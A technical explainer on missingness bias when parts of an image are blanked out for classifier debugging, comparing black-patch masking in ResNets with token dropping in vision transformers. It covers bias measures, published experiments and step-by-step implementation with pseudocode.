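# Token dropping in vision transformers as a remedy for missingness bias

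## Why blanking out part of an image can mislead a classifier

Token dropping removes part of an image from the input to an image classifier. It works on vision transformers, neural networks that process an image as a collection of small square pieces, and researchers use it to find out which parts of an image a prediction depends on. The older method is to paint over the part, usually in black. The painted area itself often changes the prediction, regardless of what it covers, and this error is called missingness bias.

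*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a photograph of a flatworm. The team gave the photograph to ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 26 million parameters, and ViT-S, a small vision transformer with 22 million. They had trained both on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, and both networks label the intact picture correctly. The team then removed patches of 16×16 pixels, either at random or in order of salience, a rough measure of how strongly a ResNet-50's output responds to each patch. Salient patches tend to lie in the foreground. The team painted the removed patches black for the ResNet-50 and dropped them before they reached the main part of the network for the ViT-S.

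| Patches removed | ResNet-50, painted black | ViT-S, dropped |
|---|---|---|
| None | flatworm | flatworm |
| Random | crossword | flatworm |
| Least salient | jigsaw puzzle | flatworm |
| Most salient | cliff dwelling | sea slug |

The ResNet-50 misclassifies the image every time, even when the least salient patches are blacked out and most of the worm should still be visible. One of its predictions is "crossword", and a photograph with randomly placed black patches does look rather like a crossword grid. Jain and colleagues conclude that the network seems to be relying on the masking pattern rather than on what remains of the picture. Another prediction, "sea slug", is a fair guess for a flatworm with its most distinctive parts hidden.

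One photograph is weak evidence, and this comparison changes both the network and the method of removal. The same team also tested the ViT-S on blacked-out images, where it showed less bias than the ResNet-50 but more than it did with dropped tokens. Part of the advantage therefore comes from the architecture and part from dropping tokens.

### Why anyone removes part of an image

A classifier can score well for reasons its builders would not accept. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) built an example of this from MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. They altered the top left corner of every image so that its brightness encoded the digit, from 0 for a zero up to 255 for a nine. Their network scored above 99% on these images. Removing the corner from the test images confirmed that the network relied heavily on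 it, which the accuracy figure alone could not have shown.

Jain and colleagues use a photograph of a dog in its owner's arms. If the owner is removed, the change in the prediction shows how much the label "dog" depends on a person being nearby. Removing the snout instead tests how much the label depends on that feature. Automated explanation methods remove different regions of the same image many times and use the results to compute a score for each region, so any error in the removal directly affects the scores.

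Removing part of a text seems easy, because deleting "not" from "the film was not good" leaves a shorter sentence that a language model can process like any other. Removing part of a photograph leaves the same rectangular grid with some of its values undefined, and most image classifiers cannot compute anything from such a grid.

The contrast between text and images is less clear than it sounds, though. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, say that one often cannot truly delete pixels or omit words from a tokenized text (one already split into the units a language model processes). In their tests on a language model, they replaced each removed word with the string UNKWORDS. A model may well accept a sentence with words left out, but the sentence can still be odd.

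### No filler is neutral

*Missingness* is the absence of a feature, here a region of an image, from a model's input. Pixels cannot simply be absent, so people replace them with other pixels. Any such replacement is a *missingness approximation*, which much of the literature calls a "baseline".

Black is an especially popular fill colour. The argument for it is that an input of zero adds nothing to a weighted sum, so a simple enough model would behave as if the pixel were not there. Jain and colleagues respond that the choice is still quite arbitrary if the model also adds constant terms, or if only part of the image is black. A more serious problem is that zero can be a meaningful value. Sturmfels and colleagues give the example of a medical model with blood sugar among its inputs. A blood sugar of zero would be fatal, so a model that has correctly learned the danger of low values will treat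 it as dangerous rather than as missing. In photographs, black is also the colour of night skies and killer whales, and in the rigged digits above, a black corner is the code for the digit zero.

Other fillers have their own faults:

- The mean colour of the dataset avoids the extremes of the scale, but it still produces flat squares with straight edges. So does a random colour. When Jain's team replaced black with the mean colour, with one random colour per image, or with a random colour for each pixel, the results closely matched those for black.
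- Noise, meaning a random value for every pixel, destroys the resemblance between neighbouring pixels that natural images have. A patch of it is at least as conspicuous as a black one.
- Blur keeps the patch looking more natural, at the price of not removing it. Jain's team could still roughly tell the class of many photographs after blurring them entirely. ResNets showed less bias with blur than with flat colours, but they still showed it.

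The last item suggests a trade-off, which Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested with 11 fillers in *Back to the Baseline*. They wanted a filler to remove information without making the image too *out-of-distribution*, meaning unlike the model's training images. They measured how much information a filler removed by how far the model's raw output scores fell as the filler covered more of the image. They measured how out-of-distribution the image was by its distance from its nearest neighbour in the training data, using the model's internal representations. None of the existing fillers did well on both measures. Fillers that removed information more thoroughly also made the image less like the training data.

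They also ran a simpler check, classifying images made entirely of one filler. A neutral filler should give every class a nearly equal score, but for most of the fillers they tried, the model confidently predicted some class. People see black and grey areas as empty and readily assume they are hiding something. For a network, what counts as empty depends on its weights and training images. When Picard's team computed an "empty" image for each of several models, the images differed widely.

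### Lost content and added artefact

A prediction on a masked image therefore mixes two effects. Let $f(x)$ be the model's score for some class on the full image $x$. Let $f(x_{\setminus S})$ be the score it would give if region $S$ were truly absent, and $f(x_{S \leftarrow b})$ the score when a filler $b$ occupies that region. Then

$$f(x) - f(x_{S \leftarrow b}) = \underbrace{f(x) - f(x_{\setminus S})}_{\text{lost content}} + \underbrace{f(x_{\setminus S}) - f(x_{S \leftarrow b})}_{\text{added artefact}}$$

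The experimenter wants the first difference on the right, but the experiment measures the left-hand side. Nobody can separate the two on a convolutional network, because such a network has no output for an image with a region absent, so the middle quantity $f(x_{\setminus S})$ is undefined. This problem does not arise in game theory, from which several explanation methods borrow their mathematics. As Sturmfels and colleagues explain, a player is either in a coalition or out of it, and the game has a value for every coalition.

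The second effect is *missingness bias*, the systematic change in predictions caused by the filler rather than by the loss of the region's content. Because the errors are systematic, averaging over many images does not remove them, though it would remove most of the damage if fillers only made predictions a little noisier.

Sridhar and colleagues found this bias in a vision transformer they had fine-tuned on brain scans. The model correctly predicted "tumor" for one clean scan, but switched to "healthy" when they blacked out patches unrelated to the tumour. The tumour was still visible, so lost content is unlikely to explain the change. Masking also pushed predictions towards "healthy" across the dataset, even when the team spared the central patches, where a tumour is most likely to be. Anyone who took the masked predictions at face value would conclude that the irrelevant tissue had been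 the evidence for the tumour. Because this model is already a transformer, the example also shows that switching architecture does not remove the bias if patches are still blacked out.

The arrangement of the blanked-out patches can also mislead the classifier. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a fixed fill value does not necessarily remove information, and removing pixels at random might even add some, since a random pattern can alter the classification more than an orderly one. The flatworm image that was classified as a crossword is consistent with this explanation.

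### Grids and sets

A convolutional network needs a filler for missing pixels because its computation requires a value at every pixel. Each layer slides *filters*, small blocks of weights, say three by three, across its input. At each position in the image, the first layer multiplies a filter's weights by the pixel values underneath, adds up the products and writes the sum into a new grid. The next layer slides its own filters over that grid, so values in deeper layers depend on wider areas of the image. At the end, a ResNet-50 averages its last grid over all positions and computes the class scores from the averages.

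Each step in a convolutional network needs a number at every position, so a filter that partly overlaps a missing region can't compute its sum. Filling the region with black fixes this, but filters that respond to edges then respond along its border. Later layers combine those responses into larger patterns, and the final average includes them.

The vision transformer, or ViT, instead splits an image into patches. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, built it by applying a network design from language processing to images with as few changes as possible. Cutting an image of $H \times W$ pixels into patches of $P \times P$ pixels gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches. A 224×224 image with 16×16 patches has 196, in 14 rows of 14. With three colour values per pixel, each patch consists of 768 numbers. A learned linear map turns these numbers into a vector of fixed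 length, called the patch's *token*.

The token does not yet contain any information about where its patch came from, so the network adds a *positional embedding*, a learned vector specific to each of the 196 places. Without it, the self-attention layers described below would give the same class prediction for a picture with its patches shuffled. A convolutional network has the layout of the grid built into every layer, whereas a ViT has to learn nearly all spatial relations between patches from its training data.

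The network also adds a *class token* to the front of the sequence, bringing the total to 197 tokens. This token has learned starting values and doesn't correspond to any patch. The network later uses it to compute the prediction.

Information moves between tokens through *self-attention*. From each token $i$ the layer computes three vectors by three learned linear maps: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. To update token $i$, it compares the query of $i$ with the key of every token $j$ by a dot product, scales the result by the square root of the vectors' length $d$, and converts the scores into weights with a function called the *softmax*:

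$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

The weights $a_{ij}$ are all positive and sum to one, so the output $o_i$ is a weighted average of the values. For example, with three tokens and scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A layer runs several such computations in parallel and adds the combined result to the token. A small network then processes each token separately. ViT-Base, one of the standard sizes, performs these steps 12 times. A final layer then turns the class token into one score per class.

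The sums in these formulas can run over any number of tokens, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues note that a ViT can handle sequences of any length that fits in memory. A patch also keeps its position when its neighbours are removed, because the network has already added the positional embedding to the patch's own token. Jain and colleagues use these properties by letting the network divide the image into patches and add the positional embeddings, then dropping the tokens of the patches they want to remove.

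The resulting prediction may not be the $f(x_{\setminus S})$ of the equation above. An appendix to *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) states that tokens can be removed without causing any missingness bias, while Jain's team, in its list of contributions, claims that dropping them "substantially mitigates" the bias. The computation does not need filler pixels, though, because tokens can be removed from a set, whereas a grid must keep all its positions. With 96 of the 196 patches dropped, the softmax runs over the other 100 and the class token.

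## How to measure the bias, and what CNNs and vision transformers show

Researchers cannot measure missingness bias directly, because they would need to know what the model would predict if the region were truly absent. Instead, they look for signs of it by masking many images and comparing the predicted classes with those for the intact images. Of the four common measures, class entropy and KL divergence use only the number of predictions for each class, while the share of unchanged predictions and WordNet similarity compare predictions image by image.

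### Measures based on class totals

Let $p(y)$ be the share of intact images that the model assigns to class $y$, and $q(y)$ the share after masking. The *class entropy* of the masked predictions is

$$H(q) = -\sum_y q(y)\,\ln q(y)$$

The entropy is zero when the model predicts the same class for every image and largest when it predicts every class equally often. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat and the maximum for $K$ classes is $\ln K$, or about 6.91 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The ImageNet validation set has the same number of images in every class, so an accurate classifier starts close to the maximum. The entropy falls if masking concentrates the classifier's predictions in a few classes.

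Take a model that predicts each of four classes for a quarter of the intact images. After masking, it predicts the first class for 70% of them and each of the others for 10%. The entropy falls from $\ln 4 = 1.386$ nats to

$$-(0.7 \ln 0.7 + 3 \times 0.1 \ln 0.1) = 0.940$$

Raising $e$ to the power of the entropy converts it to an equivalent number of equally frequent classes. The predictions were spread evenly over four classes before, and are now spread over the equivalent of about 2.6.

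Entropy depends on how evenly the predictions are spread, whichever classes receive them. Suppose a model labels 70% of intact scans "healthy" and 10% with each of three diseases, and after masking labels 70% with one of the diseases and 10% "healthy". The entropy is 0.940 nats both times. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* does register the change, because it compares the two sets of frequencies class by class. Sridhar and colleagues use it in this form:

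$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q(y)\,\ln\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

The KL divergence for the scans is 1.168 nats. For the original four-class example it is $0.7 \ln 2.8 + 0.3 \ln 0.4 = 0.446$, which equals the fall in entropy from 1.386 to 0.940. The two measures are always equal when the model's predictions on intact images are spread evenly across the classes. They differ on medical datasets, where one diagnosis is often much more common than the rest. The KL divergence becomes infinite if masking produces even one prediction of a class that the model never predicted on intact images. Adding a small constant to every count avoids this.

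Entropy and KL divergence can both miss damage completely. If a model predicted four classes equally often, and masking changed every cat prediction to dog, every dog to horse, every horse to cow and every cow to cat, every prediction would change but the class totals would stay the same. The entropy would therefore stay at 1.386, and the KL divergence would be zero.

These measures can also change when there is no bias. Once every patch has been removed from every image, the model receives the same input each time and makes the same prediction, so the class entropy falls to zero even with a perfect removal method. Some of the fall at high removal rates therefore reflects lost content. A collapse in entropy is stronger evidence of bias when much of each image is still visible.

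### Measures that follow each image

The share of unchanged predictions avoids the problem of swapped classes. If $x_i$ is an intact image, $x'_i$ its masked version and $f$ now stands for the predicted class, then

$$U = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x'_i) = f(x_i)]$$

where the bracket counts as one if the two predictions agree and zero otherwise. The class totals say little about this share. In the four-class example, anything from 0% to 55% of the predictions could have survived the masking. Some researchers report accuracy instead, which compares the masked prediction with the true label. For the purpose of debugging a model, the comparison with its own earlier prediction is more to the point, since the model may have been wrong to begin with.

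The weakness of $U$ is that it treats all changes alike. A flatworm that becomes a sea slug after losing its most distinctive parts counts the same as one that becomes a crossword. WordNet, a database of English words that places each noun under more general ones, offers a way to tell these apart. Flatworms and sea slugs are both invertebrates, so their branches meet much sooner than the branches of a flatworm and a crossword. The measure averages a similarity score $s$, which is higher for classes that are closer together in WordNet, over the set $C$ of images whose prediction changed:

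$$W = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i \in C} s\big(f(x_i), f(x'_i)\big)$$

Jain and colleagues define it this way. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, compare the masked prediction with the true label and include all images, so the two papers' scores are not interchangeable.

Leaving out the unchanged predictions means that each model's average covers a different set of images. A robust model's predictions may change only on the hardest ones. The scale is also hard to interpret, because unrelated classes can still score well above zero. When Balasubramanian and Feizi blacked out random patches and averaged their results over all removal rates, a ResNet-50 had 18.1% accuracy and a WordNet similarity of 0.571. If a correct answer scores 1, its wrong answers must have averaged nearly 0.48.

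Distance in WordNet is also a poor guide to what a picture contains. After a dog is removed from a photograph, "tennis ball" may describe what is left very well, but it is far from "dog" in WordNet. Conversely, ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds, and a model whose predictions collapsed onto one breed would score well on images of all the others.

### The main experiment

Jain and colleagues measured class entropy, the share of unchanged predictions and WordNet similarity on 10,000 images, every fifth one in the ImageNet validation set. They removed 16×16 patches step by step, either at random, most salient first or least salient first. For a ResNet-50 they painted the patches black, and for a ViT-S they dropped the corresponding tokens. A patch's salience was its average value in a saliency map computed from a standard ResNet-50. Both networks lost the same patches in the same order.

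Removing the least salient patches first should favor the ResNet over the transformer, because those are the patches a ResNet-50 responds to least.

Removing half of each image at random shifted the ResNet's predictions from an even spread over the classes towards a few classes unrelated to the photographs, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Its class entropy fell sharply as more patches were removed, and its predictions were skewed in all three removal orders. The ViT's predictions stayed roughly uniform across the classes, and its class entropy stayed high.

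The image-by-image measures show the same difference. The ResNet quickly changed its predictions even when the least salient patches were removed first, while the ViT kept most of its predictions after large parts of the image were removed. Once a quarter of the image was missing, the ResNet's new predictions were largely unrelated to the photograph's content. When the ViT changed a prediction, the new class tended to be a related one.

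Jain's team published most of these results as plots without tables of values, so the direction of the effects is much clearer than their size. Balasubramanian and Feizi, who were testing a masking method of their own for convolutional networks, provide figures for a ResNet-50 with black patches. These are averages over all removal rates:

| Order of removal (16×16 patches) | Accuracy | Class entropy (nats) |
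|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.181 | 2.574 |
| Most salient first | 0.340 | 4.570 |
| Least salient first | 0.582 | 5.406 |

Removing patches at random did more harm than removing the most salient ones first. If the damage came from lost content, removing the most salient patches should have done more harm. Balasubramanian and Feizi attribute the result to the pattern of the holes. Salient patches tend to be next to each other, so removing them leaves one large hole, whereas random removal scatters black squares across the image like a crossword. When they cut the image into irregular segments instead of squares, removing the most salient first did more harm, with an average accuracy of 0.124 compared with 0.395 for random removal.

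### Other networks, fillers and datasets

Jain's team repeated the experiment in many other settings, again mostly reporting plots.

- **Other networks.** They paired a ResNet-18, with 12 million parameters, with a ViT-T, which has only 5 million. The transformer still showed much less bias, so its advantage does not depend on being as large as its rival. They also compared the ViT-S with InceptionV3 and VGG-16, two older convolutional designs, and with a ResNet-50 trained to withstand small malicious changes to its input. The results were similar. Resistance to tiny changes spread over a whole image apparently does not carry over to large black squares.
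- **Other fillers.** As noted earlier, neither other colours nor blur removed the ResNet's bias.
- **Other patch sizes.** The team tried squares of 14, 28, 32 and 56 pixels. The ResNet was biased at every size, though less so for very large patches, which break the image up less.
- **Superpixels.** These are irregular groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. Removing 50 of them from images that had more than 130 biased the ResNet significantly, while dropping tokens substantially reduced the problem.

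The ViT did better than the ResNet in the tests with other patch sizes and superpixels, even though these tests put it at a disadvantage. Its tokens correspond to a fixed grid of 16×16 squares, and the team dropped a token if any part of its square was to be removed. Removing a 14×14 patch that overlaps four squares therefore takes 1,024 pixels from the ViT instead of 196.

The team also ran the test on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. They enlarged the images to 224×224 pixels and fine-tuned the networks they had already trained on ImageNet. The ResNet-50 again changed its predictions sooner than the ViT-S as random patches were removed. Both networks started from their ImageNet weights, so the replication is not entirely independent.

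The test on MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with boxes drawn around the objects, is closer to how people would use the method. The networks listed which of 80 kinds of object appear in a picture. The team removed the people from the 21,634 validation images that contained them, except for any area that was also inside another object's box. They then compared the list of other objects before removal, $A$, with the list after it, $B$, using the Jaccard similarity $|A \cap B| / |A \cup B|$, which is 1 if the lists are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. The ViT-S's lists were more consistent than the ResNet-50's.

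Perfect consistency may not be desirable here. A tennis racket is easier to recognise in somebody's hand, so a model may reasonably become less confident about it when the player is removed. A model that relied heavily on people as context would score badly on this test even with an ideal method of removal. The ResNet may therefore have scored worse because of the black areas, because it relied more on people, or both.

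### Black patches on a vision transformer

All of these comparisons are flawed because the ResNet gets filler pixels and the ViT gets none. It is therefore unclear whether the ViT does better because of token dropping or because it can ignore filler such as black squares anyway. If it can, dropping tokens would be an unnecessary complication.

Jain's team therefore also ran the ViT-S on images with blacked-out patches. This is the most informative control in the paper because it separates the effect of changing the network from the effect of changing the removal method. The ResNet and the ViT with black patches are different networks with the same filler. The ViT with black patches and the ViT with dropped tokens have the same network and weights, and differ only in how patches are removed.

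Both steps reduced the bias on all three measures, and changing the network alone reduced it significantly. The comparison lacks a fourth case, a ResNet with its patches dropped, because no such network exists. It therefore can't show how much dropping patches would help a network that is bad at ignoring filler, which is presumably where it would help most.

*Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021) also reports large differences between the networks, without dropping any tokens. Its method, confusingly named PatchDrop, sets the pixels of the chosen patches to zero and passes the whole image to the network. With half of the image zeroed at random, a ResNet-50 reached 0.1% accuracy on the ImageNet validation set, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. DeiT-S, a vision transformer of about the same size, reached 70%.

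Naseer and colleagues also ran a test that kept the whole picture in the input. They shrank each image to 128×128 pixels and placed it in a corner of a black 224×224 square, so that black filled about two thirds of the input. DeiT-S classified 62.9% of these images correctly and the ResNet-50 only 5.4%. Missing content can't explain the ResNet's failure, though some of it may be due to objects appearing smaller than usual.

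One likely reason for the difference is that a transformer can confine a black patch to its own token. A patch that fills a whole grid square produces a token with no edge in it, and later layers can give that token little weight. When Naseer's team averaged the attention maps of a larger DeiT over the validation set, the early layers attended to the whole image and the deeper layers mostly to the parts still visible. A convolutional network instead carries the patch's edges into its later layers.

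### Architecture or training

Naseer's comparison is also weak because the DeiT models train with heavy *data augmentation* (random alterations to the training images), while the ResNet-50 used none. Common augmentations erase rectangles or paste in pieces of other images, so a network trained on such images has an advantage when tested on images with black squares.

Jain's team avoided this problem by training both kinds of network with the same two augmentations, random cropping and horizontal flipping. A cropped image shows only part of a scene but has no holes in it, so the ViT did not do better because it alone had seen damaged images in training. The networks still differed in training as well as architecture. The ResNets trained for 90 passes through the data with a standard optimiser, whereas the ViTs followed a published training recipe for transformers, which could explain some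 of the difference in results.

Training can reduce the bias in convolutional networks. Balasubramanian and Feizi tested a second ResNet-50 that had the same architecture but was trained with strong augmentation, including some that fills gaps with grey. With random black patches, its average accuracy was 0.651, against 0.181 for the plain version, and its class entropy was 5.742 nats instead of 2.574. These entropies correspond to predictions spread evenly over about 312 and 13 classes, respectively. Jain's team also found that retraining a ResNet on images with missing patches removes much of its bias.

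Newer convolutional designs also do far better than the ResNet. Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models*, zeroed random patches in 5,000 ImageNet images and measured the accuracy of many networks, without dropping tokens from any of them. The networks included ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network that borrows several ideas from transformers, and Swin, a transformer that starts from small 4×4 patches and computes attention within local windows. The letters T, S and B stand for tiny, small and base versions.

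| Accuracy (%) | Intact | 20% removed | 50% removed | 80% removed | 50% removed, 8×8 patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 96.7 | 39.9 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 97.2 | 94.6 | 70.1 | 31.3 | 23.9 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 97.8 | 96.5 | 88.8 | 57.7 | 58.1 |
| ViT-S | 96.1 | 94.3 | 85.1 | 41.7 | 25.9 |
| ViT-B | 97.5 | 96.3 | 89.2 | 50.1 | 40.0 |
| Swin-B | 97.6 | 96.8 | 93.3 | 74.4 | 88.4 |

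*Patches are 16×16 pixels except in the last column.*

The accuracy on intact images is unusually high for ImageNet, so these 5,000 must be easy ones, and accuracies would be lower on the full set. The comparison between networks is still useful because the task was the same for all of them. Swin-B recognised 93.3% of the images with half of each missing, so the remaining halves of those images contained enough information to identify them. Lost content is therefore a very poor explanation for the ResNet's 2.4%.

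At the same removal rate, ConvNeXt-T closes about four fifths of the gap between ResNet-50 and ViT-S, and ConvNeXt-B nearly matches ViT-B. The ResNet result therefore does not justify concluding that convolutional networks cannot handle black patches. But ConvNeXt differs from the ResNet in both training and design, and this table cannot separate the effects of the two differences.

The last column shows how much the transformer depends on the size of the holes. A 16×16 hole can cover exactly one ViT token, but an 8×8 hole covers a quarter of one and leaves a black edge inside it. When 8×8 holes remove half the image, ViT-B falls from 89.2% to 40.0%, well below ConvNeXt-B. Swin-B, whose smaller patches fit inside such holes, loses only about five points.

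Naseer and colleagues also found that their transformers coped significantly better when the size of the holes was a multiple of the model's patch size. When the team shifted the holes off the patch grid, most of the transformers still outperformed the ResNet-50, but the accuracy of ViT-L, the largest of them, dropped significantly. The team suggests that ViT-L's size may have contributed, as may its training, which was the only one without DeiT's heavy augmentation. Some of the transformers' advantage in the control with black patches may therefore come from the choice of 16×16 holes, which match a ViT's patch grid, rather than from the architecture.

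The measured bias also depends on what replaces the missing patches. Lee, Bargal and colleagues (2023), in *Hardwiring ViT Patch Selectivity into CNNs using Patch Mixing*, replaced patches with pieces of other photographs and compared ConvNeXt with Swin models of equal size and very similar accuracy on intact images. ConvNeXt lost much more accuracy than Swin, and the gap widened as more patches were replaced. Both designs normally train with random erasing, so general practice with missing regions probably doesn't explain the difference. After training on images with mixed-in patches, ConvNeXt matched the ordinary Swin. The same training helped Swin little on this test. This suggests that the transformer's design provides a robustness to foreign patches that a convolutional network has to learn from suitable examples.

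The architecture therefore accounts for a substantial part of the robustness to missing patches, and probably for most of the advantage over a plain ResNet-50. With half the image blacked out, Malik's ViT-S is only 11 points below its accuracy on intact images, and some of that drop must be due to lost content. Token dropping therefore has little room to improve accuracy at moderate removal rates, at least on easy images. It has much more room at 80% removal, where the ViT-S falls to 41.7% but Swin-B reaches 74.4%.

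Besides accuracy, another reason to drop tokens is that the colour chosen for missing patches then cannot affect the result. A ViT that stays accurate with black patches still computes something from them, and they can bias its predictions, as they did in the brain-scan model of Sridhar and colleagues.

### Unchanged predictions can mislead

The ViT's stable predictions do not prove that dropping tokens removes a region cleanly. A model that predicted "flatworm" for every image would also have a perfect score for unchanged predictions and a KL divergence of zero. Its low class entropy on intact images would reveal the problem, but a less extreme model that responds only weakly to any single region would be harder to detect.

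Bias can also go unnoticed when it agrees with the original prediction. If black patches push a model towards "healthy", scans that it already called healthy will keep their label, so they raise the share of unchanged predictions even though the model is biased. Breaking the results down by original prediction exposes the bias, because only the scans first labelled as tumours change label.

A model may also classify an image correctly from what is left. Photographs contain a lot of redundant information. One ear of a dog makes the other nearly redundant, and a lead and a park bench make some sort of dog likely even with both ears gone. The outline of the removed area can also reveal the object. Malik and colleagues removed the patches that held 40% of the foreground information, as judged by a separate network, and their ViT-S still classified 89.8% of the images correctly. That accuracy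 shows impressive robustness, but it doesn't measure how cleanly the patches were removed.

Finally, a method that fails to remove anything will leave predictions unchanged. Light blur, for example, leaves a dog recognizable. Choosing a filler by this measure alone would therefore favor the one that removes the least.

A better test is whether predictions mostly survive the loss of patches that don't matter to the model and change when it loses the ones that do. The gap between the removal orders is therefore more informative than either curve alone. The plain ResNet-50 clearly fails this test, since removing random patches hurts it more than removing its most salient ones. For the ViT, the WordNet comparison by Jain's team provides a second kind of evidence. When the prediction changes, it usually moves to a related class, as one would expect of a model that is still using the visible part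 of the image. Even this can't establish that the model would make the same prediction if the region were truly absent, because there is nothing to compare it with.

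## How to drop tokens, step by step

Token dropping changes only a few lines of a vision transformer's code, but most mistakes in those lines produce no error message. A network whose patches have the wrong positions, or whose tokens still contain traces of the removed region, returns a prediction as usual. For a standard ViT with 196 patches, the correct order is:

1. Cut the whole image into patches and turn every patch into a token, including the unwanted ones.
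2. Add to each token the positional embedding of its place in the full grid.
3. Keep the class token and the tokens of the visible patches, and delete the rest.
4. Run all the layers on the shortened sequence.
5. Compute the class scores from the class token.

```
function predict_dropped(image, keep):     # keep: indices of visible patches, 0 to 195
    tokens = embed_patches(image)          # 196 tokens
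    tokens = tokens + patch_positions      # 196 positional embeddings
    tokens = tokens[keep]                  # the removal itself
    tokens = join(class_token, tokens)     # class token, with its own embedding
    for layer in layers:
        tokens = layer(tokens)
    return classify(tokens[0])             # tokens[0] is the class token
```

Jain and colleagues use this order, and their ViT takes the indices of the tokens to drop as an optional argument. The network's weights stay the same.

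### Why the order matters

Suppose a researcher deletes every second patch and only then assigns positions. The 98 remaining tokens receive the first 98 positional embeddings, which belong to the top seven rows of the grid. Counting from zero, patch 100 comes from row 7, column 2, but it gets the embedding of patch 50, in row 3, column 8. The network therefore processes a scrambled picture squeezed into the top half of the frame, and any change in its prediction partly reflects the scrambling.

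Deleting tokens too late causes a different problem, because the first attention layer already spreads the content of every patch to the other tokens. In the earlier example with three tokens, the third received 9% of the weight. If that token belongs to an unwanted patch and is deleted after this layer, the patch's content stays in the average with that weight. Deletion after the last layer would not change the predictions of a model that reads them from the class token, so the model would look perfectly robust.

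Late deletion can be harmless when the aim is speed. In *PixelPrune*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) sped up models that read documents and screenshots by discarding blocks of pixels that duplicate a neighbouring block. They tried the same deletions at several depths of the vision transformer in Qwen3-VL-2B, a model that answers questions about images. Accuracy on DocVQA, a test on scanned documents, was 92.0% with deletion before the transformer, 92.1% after its first block of layers and 92.2% after its last. This does not make late deletion safe for studying missingness, because the team wanted to preserve the information in the image, so content that had already spread to other tokens could only help.

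### Deletion and attention masking

*Attention masking* keeps all 197 tokens in the sequence but sets every attention score towards a removed token to minus infinity before the softmax. Let $K$ be the set of kept tokens, including the class token, let $R$ be the set of removed tokens, and let $s_{ij}$ be the scaled score between the query of token $i$ and the key of token $j$. For two kept tokens $i$ and $j$, the weight is

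$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{l \in K} \exp(s_{il}) + \sum_{l \in R} \exp(-\infty)} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{l \in K} \exp(s_{il})}$$

because $\exp(-\infty)$ is zero. The right-hand side is what the softmax computes when the removed tokens are absent. The weight towards every removed token is zero, so the weighted average of the values is the same as well.

The other operations in a layer treat each token separately, so kept tokens that enter a layer identical under both methods also leave it identical. They are identical when they enter the first layer, so they stay identical through the last, and the class token gives the same prediction. Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, make this argument for a mask applied in every layer. The layers still update the removed tokens, but no kept token attends to them. If even one layer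 lacks the mask, content from the removed patches enters the kept tokens there.

An example shows the agreement and two ways it can fail. The three tokens again have scores 2, 1 and 0, and their values are the single numbers 10, 20 and 90. The third token belongs to the removed patch.

| Procedure | Weights | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 19.65 |
| Third token deleted before the layer | 0.731, 0.269 | 12.69 |
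| Third score set to minus infinity | 0.731, 0.269, 0 | 12.69 |
| Third weight set to zero after the softmax | 0.665, 0.245, 0 | 11.55 |
| Third token deleted after the layer | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 19.65 |

If the token's weight is zeroed after the softmax, the remaining weights sum to only 0.91, instead of 1 as they would after deletion. Another easy mistake is setting the score to zero instead of minus infinity. In this example the third score is already zero, so that would remove nothing.

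Masking is equivalent to deleting tokens, but it lets images with different numbers of missing patches share a batch. Graphics processors work on batches stored as rectangular arrays, in which every image needs the same number of tokens. An image that has lost 50 patches has 147 tokens left, while one that has lost 120 has 77. Covert and colleagues draw the number of visible patches at random for each image, so the counts rarely match. They keep every token and mask those of the removed patches. Jain's team deletes the tokens, pads the shorter sequences with dummy tokens and masks the dummies.

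Deletion takes less compute. After 98 patches are deleted, 99 tokens remain, and each layer compares 99² pairs of tokens instead of 197², about a quarter as many. If every image in a batch loses the same number of patches, deletion needs no padding or mask.

A short test can confirm that an implementation is correct:

```
keep  = a random subset of the patches
noisy = image with random noise in the removed patches

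a = predict_dropped(image, keep)
b = predict_masked(image, keep)
c = predict_dropped(noisy, keep)

check that max|a - b| < 0.0001 and max|a - c| < 0.0001
```

The test compares raw class scores because different sets of scores can produce the same label. It should run in 32-bit precision with dropout (the random zeroing of values during training) switched off. Tiny differences between `a` and `b` are normal because the two versions may add the same numbers in a different order.

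Comparing `a` with `b` catches positions assigned after deletion, because the masked version keeps the full grid. It also catches a layer that is missing its mask. The comparison with `c` catches leaks that both versions share, such as an embedding step that mixes neighbouring patches before any are removed. The noise has to go in after any resizing, because resizing blends nearby pixels and would carry some of the noise into visible patches. The code should also reproduce the ordinary prediction when `keep` contains all 196 patches.

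### Models that average their tokens

Some vision transformers have no class token and compute the prediction from the average of their final patch tokens. The average must then cover only the visible patches $V$:

$$\bar{z} = \frac{1}{|V|} \sum_{i \in V} z_i$$

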